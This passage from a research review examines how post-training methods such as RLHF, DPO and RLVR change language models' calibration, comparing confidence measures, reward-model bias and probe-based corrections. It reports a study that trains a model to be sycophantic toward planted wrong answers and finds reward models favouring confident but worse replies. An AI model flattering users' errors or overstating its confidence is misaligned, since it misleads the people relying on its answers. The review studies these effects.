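The table alone is enough for a rough estimate of that confidence. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and equals that gap when a model is overconfident in every bin. Accuracy plus ECE is therefore an upper limit on average confidence, and a good estimate of it for models as overconfident as these. For Gemma-3-12B, the sum is 44 per cent before post-training and 93 per cent after. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier directly measured average confidence on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where it rose from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent.

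By the same sum, estimated confidence among the post-trained Gemma models rises with size, from 80 per cent for the smallest to 96 per cent for the largest. ECE falls from 0.66 to 0.48 only because accuracy rises faster than confidence, so the fall is not evidence that post-training did less damage to the larger models' calibration.

### The chat format and the exception of Llama

Post-trained models also receive questions in a chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Base models normally see no such markers. A comparison that uses the template only for the post-trained model therefore changes both the training and the prompt format.

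*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effects of post-training and the template by testing six finished models on MMLU with and without the template. Post-training raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7, so on average the template is not the main cause of the increase.

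Llama 3.1 is an exception. For the 8-billion-parameter version, ECE was 0.066 in the base model, 0.118 in the post-trained model without the template, and 0.167 with it, so the template raised ECE about as much as the training did. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.057, 0.080 and 0.109. By contrast, Gemma 3 4B went from 0.062 to 0.384 without a template.

Other measurements also show that Llama lost less calibration than its competitors on MMLU. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 10.8 per cent for the finished Llama-3.1-8B, 16.7 for Qwen2.5-14B and 23.8 for Gemma-3-27B. Post-training evidently doesn't have to harm calibration as much as it did in Gemma. But Llama's advantage depends partly on the test. On GPQA, where the finished 8-billion model got only 29 per cent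 of answers right, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier measured an ECE of 32.0 per cent, so a developer who checked calibration only on MMLU would have missed most of the miscalibration.

These results use token probabilities, whose calibration Christiano expected to get worse with preference training. He expected the calibration of stated confidence to stay about the same, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues have evidence against this. They showed each model the four answer options one at a time and asked for the percentage chance that each was correct. Averaged over the six pairs of models, ECE rose from 0.39 for the base models to 0.61 for the finished models in chat format.

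Both numbers are very poor. One option in four is right, so a model that said 86 per cent about every option would score 0.61. The test is harsher than ordinary use because it includes wrong options that the model would never have chosen, which people seldom ask a model to rate. Even so, all six models got worse, and answer-picking alone can't explain why a model would state a higher percentage for wrong answers.

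### Free-text answers

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people ask language models. Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory on free-text answers, in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They measured sampling confidence from 50 replies per question at temperature 1.

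Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a full sentence. Even models with under a billion parameters were calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Small base models were less accurate than large ones, but their confidence was correspondingly lower. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

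The researchers also tested their conjecture that a base model is calibrated if it can predict its own answers in advance. They trained prediction add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K problems. Models whose add-ons predicted the answers well tended to be well calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the test covered only one family of models and one set of problems.

Base models that reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems were underconfident, whereas finished models were overconfident. Confidence here is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. If 30 of 50 attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over various wrong ones, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence is only 60 per cent.

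Whether this is a fault depends on what the confidence is meant to measure. A confidence of 0.6 is much too low as the chance that the majority answer is right, but exactly right as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is the more useful figure for someone who reads only one reply. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. So comparing a base model that answers immediately with a post-trained model that reasons first can mix the effects of post-training and reasoning, which sometimes work in opposite directions.

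**One model at three stages.** The most informative released models are three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

We would expect this result from their theory. It is also consistent with the work of Xiao, Hou and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence after alignment to preference collapse and try to repair it with further fine-tuning. But the result comes from a single DPO run, with one set of preferences and one value of β, and different settings could have done more or less damage.

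### What a released pair leaves open

Most developers don't publish the intermediate versions of a model from post-training. When Gemma-3-12B's expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.02 before post-training to 0.53 after, outsiders can't tell which stage caused the increase or whether another stage partly reversed it. These comparisons show that something in post-training raises confidence, but not that training on people's preferences is the cause.

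Comparing the two versions layer by layer narrows the possibilities a little. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can apply its final output step to any layer to see which answer the model would give at that point. Luo and colleagues did this for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and measured how much the two versions' probabilities for the answer options differed at each layer.

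When both versions gave the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they gave different answers, their probabilities were still similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply at some middle layer.

Sharpening would produce the first pattern. It can't produce the second by itself, because it never changes which lettered option the model ranks highest. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model more confident in answers it already had on some questions and changed how it reached an answer on others. Finding out which training stage was responsible would take an experiment that changes one stage at a time.

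### Reward models that favour high confidence

The reward model used in RLHF is one possible cause of overconfidence. If it gives higher scores to replies that sound sure, training will teach the language model to sound sure. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of paired replies in which one is better than the other. They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

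The table gives percentages calculated from the researchers' counts. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are ordinary reward models. Tulu 2 is a language model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because the change in its probabilities implies a reward. The last column shows results for the Llama 3 model after they retrained it to correct the bias.

| How often the model preferred... | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO | Llama 3 | Llama 3, retrained |
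|---|---|---|---|---|
| the better reply, with no confidence shown | 92 | 75 | 83 | 82 |
| high to low confidence on the same better reply | 97 | 60 | 97 | 64 |
| high to low confidence on the same worse reply | 87 | 59 | 94 | 38 |
| a worse reply with high confidence to a better one with low | 59 | 36 | 52 | 31 |

Favouring high confidence is reasonable when the reply is good, but in the third row ArmoRM preferred the higher number 87 per cent of the time even though the reply was the worse of its pair. In the last row, attaching numbers made it choose the worse reply more than half the time, although it had picked the better one 92 per cent of the time without them.

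The bias was much weaker in the DPO model. A worse reply in RewardBench may be accurate but lose on tone or length, so high confidence in it isn't always a mistake. The confidence numbers were also added artificially, and these reward models had probably seldom been trained on replies that included them. The test shows that the bias exists, but not how much of it passes to a language model trained on the rewards.

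### How much of the bias reaches the trained model

Leng and colleagues trained fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. They then prompted both models to state their confidence on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons.

They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but ECE rose in only 11 of their 24 comparisons. On GSM8K with reasoning, for instance, Llama's ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because its accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent while its confidence stayed about the same. The sum of accuracy and ECE, which estimates average confidence, rose in all 24 comparisons, but never by more than 2.3 points, because the models already stated an average confidence of about 86 per cent or more before PPO. Ordinary PPO therefore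 raised stated confidence, but most of the overconfidence came before PPO.

A variant of the experiment gives stronger evidence that the reward model is at fault. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts never asked for a confidence number, so the reward model never scored one. The variant used the same reward model but asked for a confidence number in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

Llama then learned to state near-maximum confidence, with an estimated average of 96 per cent or more on every set of questions. ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons. On SciQ, a set of science questions that Llama answered directly, AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The effect on Mistral was weaker, with ECE higher in 6 of 12 comparisons. For Llama at least, this is good evidence that a biased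 reward can make stated confidence unreliable when the responses it scores include a confidence number.

### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias. Neither needs an answer key, because both use the reward model's score for a reply as a proxy for correctness.

**PPO-M** changes the reward model. It retrains it on copies of the same reply with different confidence numbers, using the loss

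−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high)),

where r is the reward and σ the logistic function. This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better reply and low confidence on the worse one. As the table shows, the retrained model mostly did so, and it judged replies without numbers as well as before.

**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. It removes the confidence number from a reply, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares that with a running average R of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

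r + 2 × (r − R) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. A good reply that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, but 1.2 if it stated 0.1. A poor reply that scores 0 earns −0.8 if the model stated 0.9, but 0.8 if it stated 0.1.

PPO-C lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did so in 23. One of the largest gains was on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where PPO-C cut Llama's ECE from 0.17 to 0.05 when it answered directly, with accuracy almost unchanged. Calibration remained poor on GSM8K without reasoning, where Llama got about one problem in ten right and ECE was still at least 0.80 under both methods.

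Lower ECE did not always mean more informative confidence. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was 0.58 both before and after PPO-C, so the training had moved confidence scores closer to the average accuracy without making them more useful for identifying errors.

One reason may be that the PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a model thinks a reply is slightly more likely to score a given amount above average than the same amount below, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of 1, not slightly above 0.5. The PPO-M loss has a similar gap, since it specifies which direction the confidence should move but not how far. The improvement in ECE shows that removing a bad incentive helps, even when the new reward doesn't specifically favor accurate confidence.

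The corrections reduced helpfulness only slightly, if at all. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, Llama scored 7.34 before PPO, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, the scores were 10.0, 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. The corrected models kept most of the benefit of preference training, so that benefit did not come from overconfidence. Both tests mostly involve requests without confidence numbers, though, so they can't show whether people would like lower stated confidence.

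Leng and colleagues also added their loss to DPO and applied it to a Mistral model that had already been trained with DPO. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10 when the model answered directly. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data lowered it to 0.21, so the new loss accounts for only part of the gain. Discrimination also improved here, with AUROC on GSM8K with reasoning rising from 0.53 to 0.72. The Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

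### Training a model to agree with errors

Judges may also reward agreement with the user, which would damage calibration in a different way. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate this effect by using group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train Qwen3-8B to accept false suggestions. GRPO samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reply scored 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, -1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. Language that sounded certain added up to 0.5.

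Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's ECE was not significantly different from the original's (a difference of 0.006, p = 0.38) or from the trivia-tuned version's. The 95 per cent intervals ran from 0.075 to 0.126 for the original and from 0.082 to 0.135 for the sycophantic model, so the experiment couldn't have detected an effect this small.

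The result also doesn't rule out that sycophancy harms calibration, because the training didn't readily make Qwen3-8B sycophantic. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also describes the starting model both as raw pre-trained weights and as instruction-tuned, so it's unclear how much post-training it had already had.

A more basic problem is that the MMLU questions contained no suggestion from a user, so a bias towards agreement could not have affected the results. A natural follow-up would be to add a wrong suggestion to half the questions and compare confidence in the two halves.

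Sahoo also recalibrated the three models with a more flexible method related to temperature scaling. The ECE afterward was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the trivia-tuned model, and 0.060 for the original. Sahoo argues from the first two figures that the sycophantic model retained some damage, but the original model was worse than both. With 800 test questions, these differences are too small to support the claim that sycophancy caused lasting damage.

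### Rewards for correctness alone

In RLVR, a program checks the answer, so if RLVR also harms calibration, the cause can't be a judge's preference for confident replies. One possible cause is the way the reward treats doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing work by Kalai and colleagues, note that benchmarks usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also favors guessing.

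Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured how confidence changed as they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers.

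Higher confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise as much. A version of ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362 after training. The training therefore added some overconfidence, though much less than the model already had.

Ma and colleagues explain the rise with a proof that maximising the rate of correct answers, with nothing to keep the probabilities spread out, leads a model to put all its probability on one correct reply. The conclusion is too strong, because spreading the probability over many correct replies earns the same maximum reward. Reaching that maximum only requires leaving no probability on wrong answers. High confidence is then accurate on problems the model can solve, but it does harm on new problems if the model is just as sure when it is wrong.

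### Supervised training compared with RLVR

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct option as the target, while RLVR used GRPO with a reward for choosing that option. The tasks were answering commonsense questions and deciding whether a prompt was safe.

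The largest model started with an accuracy of 80.5 per cent and an ECE of 16.8 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy and ECE were 81.3 and 6.0 per cent after supervised training, and 83.8 and 14.8 per cent after GRPO. For all three models on all four test sets, GRPO left ECE lower than it had been at the start but higher than supervised training did.

RLVR didn't make calibration worse by this measure. The improvement came from higher accuracy, since almost all of the confidence scores stayed near 1. The starting models were already extremely overconfident, and RLVR didn't correct that.

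To find the reason, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 replies per question from the starting models. Between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the replies gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99, whether or not it was correct. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, and these models produced hardly any cautious ones.

They then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option at least 92 per cent of the time, and its confidence was again close to 1. The model is apparently just copying the conclusion of its reasoning when it writes the letter, so the letter's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

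The experiment changed both the training objective and the point at which confidence was measured, which weakens the comparison between supervised training and GRPO. The supervised models chose an option immediately, so any doubt about the question had to show in their token probabilities. The GRPO models reasoned first, and by the time they answered, the probability of the answer letter no longer reflected their earlier doubt. Part of the overconfidence attributed to RLVR may therefore come from measuring confidence at the answer letter, after the model has reasoned its way to an option.

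### Confidence before and after reasoning

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by measuring confidence at several points. It compares three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, and another had reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The third had on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own solutions while a stronger model supplied the target probabilities for each token. The paper measures confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are.

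A model's confidence before it starts reasoning should predict whether it will solve the problem. The starting model's AUROC for this prediction averaged 0.59 across four test sets. Supervised training lowered it to 0.53, and distillation raised it to 0.64. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.32, which is worse than chance, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail than about those it would solve.

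If a developer knew in advance to reverse the ranking, it would still be informative, scoring 0.68, better than any of the other models. But the unreversed figure ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the test sets, and it is unclear what it reflects. Before reasoning, the measure covers only the first token of the reply, so a model that opens nearly every solution with the same phrase will look confident for reasons unrelated to the problem.

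The models ranked differently once the reasoning was complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth. Keeping only the most confident tenth raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, but lowered the other two models' accuracy by about five points. Token confidence over the whole solution evidently separated correct solutions from incorrect ones better in the model trained only on correctness.

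That outcome differs from the one in Leng and colleagues' experiment, where a biased reward model pushed Llama's stated confidence towards the maximum and removed most of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Correctness-only training also raises confidence, but it doesn't favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant one, because neither earns any reward. The contrast is only suggestive, because one experiment measured stated numbers and the other measured token probabilities, and they started from different models. A fair test would train copies of one base model on each kind of reward and take both measurements from each copy.

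## Tests that read confidence differently without retraining

Post-training makes models more confident, but comparing base and post-trained models doesn't show whether it destroys information about which answers are likely to be right or only hides it. A post-trained model that reports 0.95 on nearly everything may still distinguish internally between answers a base model would have given 0.6 and answers it would have given 0.9. Researchers can test for this without changing the weights, by rescaling the model's probabilities, prompting it differently or reading its internal activations. These tests leave the model's ordinary replies unchanged, so they don't make it less helpful.

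A lower ECE is weak evidence that the search has succeeded, because a method can lower ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. Recovered information should also help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which would raise AUROC, or lower the Brier score once average confidence matches accuracy.

### One temperature for many questions

Kadavath and colleagues ran the simplest test in 2022, as a side experiment. They found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless had very poorly calibrated probabilities. Dividing its log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three evaluations. This matched an earlier result on gender bias, where RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Both results fit the theory that this training had mostly sharpened the models' probabilities, which a higher temperature can reverse.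 Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair.

Adjusting the temperature can correct a model's level of confidence, but it barely changes how answers rank, so it can't restore distinctions that are no longer in the probabilities.

Jin and colleagues tested how well a single temperature transfers between datasets in newer models. They fitted the temperature either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies. The table shows ECE on the multiple-choice test.

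| Model | No correction | Fitted on Alpaca | Fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature fitted on similar questions brought every model's calibration error below 0.06. When the temperature was fitted on Alpaca instead, it made calibration worse for two of the four models. The Alpaca test is harsh because both the subject and the format change, from free text to lettered options, and Jin and colleagues don't separate the two effects. But a general assistant routinely handles requests that differ in these ways, and its developer can't fit a new temperature for each one.

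### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit one without known answers. They choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the base model's, which is usually well calibrated.

Fitting the temperature on every question makes it too high. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, while the finished model gives B 0.95. Raising the temperature lowers the finished model's confidence in B towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match to 0.4 is an infinitely high temperature. Enough questions like this will push the fitted temperature too high for the others. The base model's 0.4 is also a poor target. Luo and colleagues show that when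 the two models disagree, the base model's confidence underestimates how often the finished model is right.

Disagreement-aware confidence alignment therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. It improved calibration by up to 15 per cent on common benchmarks. Its remaining weakness is that it applies the same temperature to the questions it dropped, without checking confidence on them. Post-training changed the answers to those questions, so they are perhaps the ones where a user would most like a reliable figure.

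*DiCal* (2026) objects to ordinary temperature scaling on related grounds. It reports that extreme overconfidence in finished models is associated with unusually low entropy in a measure of how their predictions develop from layer to layer, and argues that rescaling the final probabilities does not affect this earlier change.

### When a temperature does improve discrimination

Temperature barely affects discrimination, except with free-text answers. When an evaluator measures sampling confidence, changing the temperature of each token changes which answers the model writes, and so how they group by meaning. This can undo damage that rescaling the confidences after grouping cannot, such as sharpening that favoured a single common wording.

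In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted one token-level temperature to each of three finished models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew ten replies per question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely the replies spread across the groups. The AUROC figures below measure how well that spread separated right answers from wrong ones for Qwen2.5-7B. The answer judged was always the one the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step.

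| Question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Changing the temperature cannot change that answer, so the gain comes from reading confidence in the same answers more accurately. On the first two sets, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 accounts for most of the gain, and fitting adds only a point or two. Fitting matters more on SQuAD, where the model gets a passage containing the answer.

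Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including one that learns a separate temperature for each token, but a single temperature generally did better. They think the flexible methods overfit to filler words, which have little to do with whether the answer is right. They tested only questions with short answers. It is less clear what calibration would mean for a summary that is half correct.

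### Asking the model how sure it is

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, so *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared confidence estimated by sampling answers with the confidence models state when asked. It tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

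Sampling confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked for a guess and how likely it is to be correct. In another version, the model gives four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability is kept. GPT-4's results are below. The Brier scores were computed after temperature scaling, which removes much of the error in the overall level of confidence.

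| Test | Measure | Sampling | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | ECE | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| TriviaQA | Brier | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| SciQ | ECE | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| SciQ | Brier | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| TruthfulQA | ECE | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| TruthfulQA | Brier | 0.362 | 0.227 | 0.245 |

On TriviaQA, asking cut ECE by more than two-thirds. The Brier score got slightly worse, though, so the stated numbers were closer to the right level without telling a user more about which answers to doubt. A second measure agrees. Tian and colleagues tracked accuracy as the model answered only its most confident share of the questions, and the area under that curve fell from 0.950 to 0.937. (They call this AUC, but unlike AUROC it depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking.)

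TruthfulQA gives better evidence that asking GPT-4 for its confidence can recover information that sampling misses. ECE stayed high at 0.350, but the Brier score fell from 0.362 to 0.227 and the area under the curve rose from 0.462 to 0.622. The benchmark's questions invite common misconceptions, and a model that repeats a misconception in all ten samples has a sampling confidence of 1. GPT-4 could apparently still state a lower confidence for some of these answers. Part of the improvement may come from better answers, because the two prompts can produce different ones.

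Asking for four guesses mainly lowered the model's stated confidence. On TruthfulQA it reduced ECE from 0.350 to 0.198, while the Brier score rose a little and the area under the curve hardly changed. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Dividing probability among four guesses also leaves less for the first.

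The difference between level and information is clearest in a weaker model. For Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, using stated confidence cut ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 but worsened the scaled Brier score from 0.156 to 0.186. Claude 1 showed the same pattern.

### Later tests of stated confidence

Tests on newer models mostly go against the advice to just ask a model how confident it is. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models MMLU questions without the answer options. Confidence obtained by prompting was poorly calibrated. As the models became more accurate, its calibration didn't improve and its AUROC rose only slightly.

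*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability in seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, the two had similar expected calibration error (ECE), but stated confidence was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. In the African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561, against 0.429 for token probability, and the gap remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer.

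Results for the largest models are similar. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a research programme that tested seven frontier models, and the stated confidence of all seven failed a check of whether it was a valid signal of correctness. The paper adds that the spread of a model's token probabilities in a single reply distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than stated confidence does.

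These studies don't quite contradict Tian and colleagues, who in 2023 compared stated confidence with a count of ten free-text samples. Several later tests instead compared it with token probabilities on lettered options. Earlier studies that Kim and Kang review also disagree. One found token confidence better for less common questions, and another found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. Asking the model for its confidence still takes the least computation for someone who sees only its replies, but there is little reason to prefer this method when token probabilities are available.

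One compromise, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True), is to show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to "true". On their base models, these probabilities were poorly calibrated without worked examples, usually near 50 per cent, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question helped further on short answers.

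P(True) is also better calibrated than stated confidence in finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two on the same models and MMLU options, asking about each option separately. The average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages, 0.50 for phrases such as "somewhat high" and 0.29 for P(True), which the researchers read as a probability instead of a written number.

### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

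A chat model usually rates its confidence in something it has just said. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects the rating. They presented each question and candidate answer in two ways, once with the answer in the assistant's message and once in the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by an average of 10 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 26 for phrases. The last figure is the paper's claimed improvement of up to 26 per cent. The reduction varied a lot between models. For phrases, it was 44 points for Qwen3 30B but under 3 points, and not statistically significant, for Llama 3.1 70B.

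This result may be surprising, because preference training often makes models agree with users. It might also offer applications a simple way to correct the bias, which is to paste a model's answer into a new request as the user's own suggestion and ask the model how confident it is in that answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECE, Brier scores and average confidence, none of which isolates discrimination. The averages suggest that much of the gain came from lower confidence overall, because stated percentages fell by 18 points and confidence expressed in phrases fell by 27, almost exactly as much as ECE did. An equal drop for right and wrong options would leave AUROC unchanged. The experiment shows more clearly that stated confidence partly reflects something other than the answer. It changed by as much as 27 points depending on the speaker, although an answer is no more likely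 to be true because a user wrote it.

### What probes find in hidden states

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. A probe that predicts errors is useful whether or not those numbers encode a belief.

By that standard, probes can do much better than a model's own statements. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested reasoning models from two families, with up to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions. A linear probe took a weighted sum of the hidden-state values from just before each answer, and its estimates were far better calibrated than the confidence the models stated.

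The comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe is trained on answers already marked right or wrong and the stated number is not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with confidence taken from the model's output. Before any correction, the probes matched or beat the output-based measures. The study then applied Platt scaling to both, which uses marked answers to fit a simple curve from scores to probabilities. After that, the output-based measures generally had the lower ECE, though a linear probe kept the best Brier score. Much of the probe's advantage in calibration had therefore come from training on marked answers, but it may have kept a small advantage in discrimination.

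It is uncertain whether probes predict success better than token probabilities do. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the model's own log-probabilities. On a second model, the probe scored 0.842 and the log-probabilities 0.838, but only 19 problems were informative.

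Probes may be more useful before the model has stated an answer, when there is no answer probability to read. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined replies that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text and 0.641 for a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and reply. A fine-tuned language model given the same text predicted better than these simpler methods, and the probe did not clearly beat it across questions, so much of the information the probe used was apparently also available in the text.

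In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal representation of the question or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own representation gave no advantage, which they attributed to how often models agree with one another. If so, such a probe mostly measures how hard a question is. That is useful, but it is closer to a success rate on similar questions than to a check of the particular answer.

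### How well probes transfer

Kadavath and colleagues built an early predictor similar to these probes. They gave a 52-billion-parameter model an extra output and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. The labels came from 30 attempts at each question. Training also changed the weights of the copy of the model that made the predictions, so the result shows what a model can learn about its own knowledge, which may be more than a frozen model already represents. The table gives AUROC on five kinds of task.

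| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A predictor trained on trivia could predict success to some extent on every task, but on most other tasks it did much less well than one trained more broadly. Its ranking also carried over better than its calibration. On arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after broader training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports the same pattern on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where its probe still ranked answers usefully but its confidence scores no longer matched how often the answers were right.

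Kapoor and colleagues found that probes on a frozen model's features typically generalise too weakly to be useful. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, agree that hidden states contain information about errors, but found that how well probes generalise depends on the skill a task requires. A developer who wants one confidence measure for every kind of request therefore has the same problem with a probe as with a temperature.

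### A single direction for correctness

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, they report that a single direction in a model's hidden states identifies correct answers much better than the probabilities the model gives to the wording of each answer.

One test scores an answer by how far the model's hidden state lies along a direction associated with right answers. The direction is the average difference between the hidden states recorded after right and wrong answers to 50 questions with known answers. Scoring answers this way raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 48 to 80 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. In a smaller Qwen model, the direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

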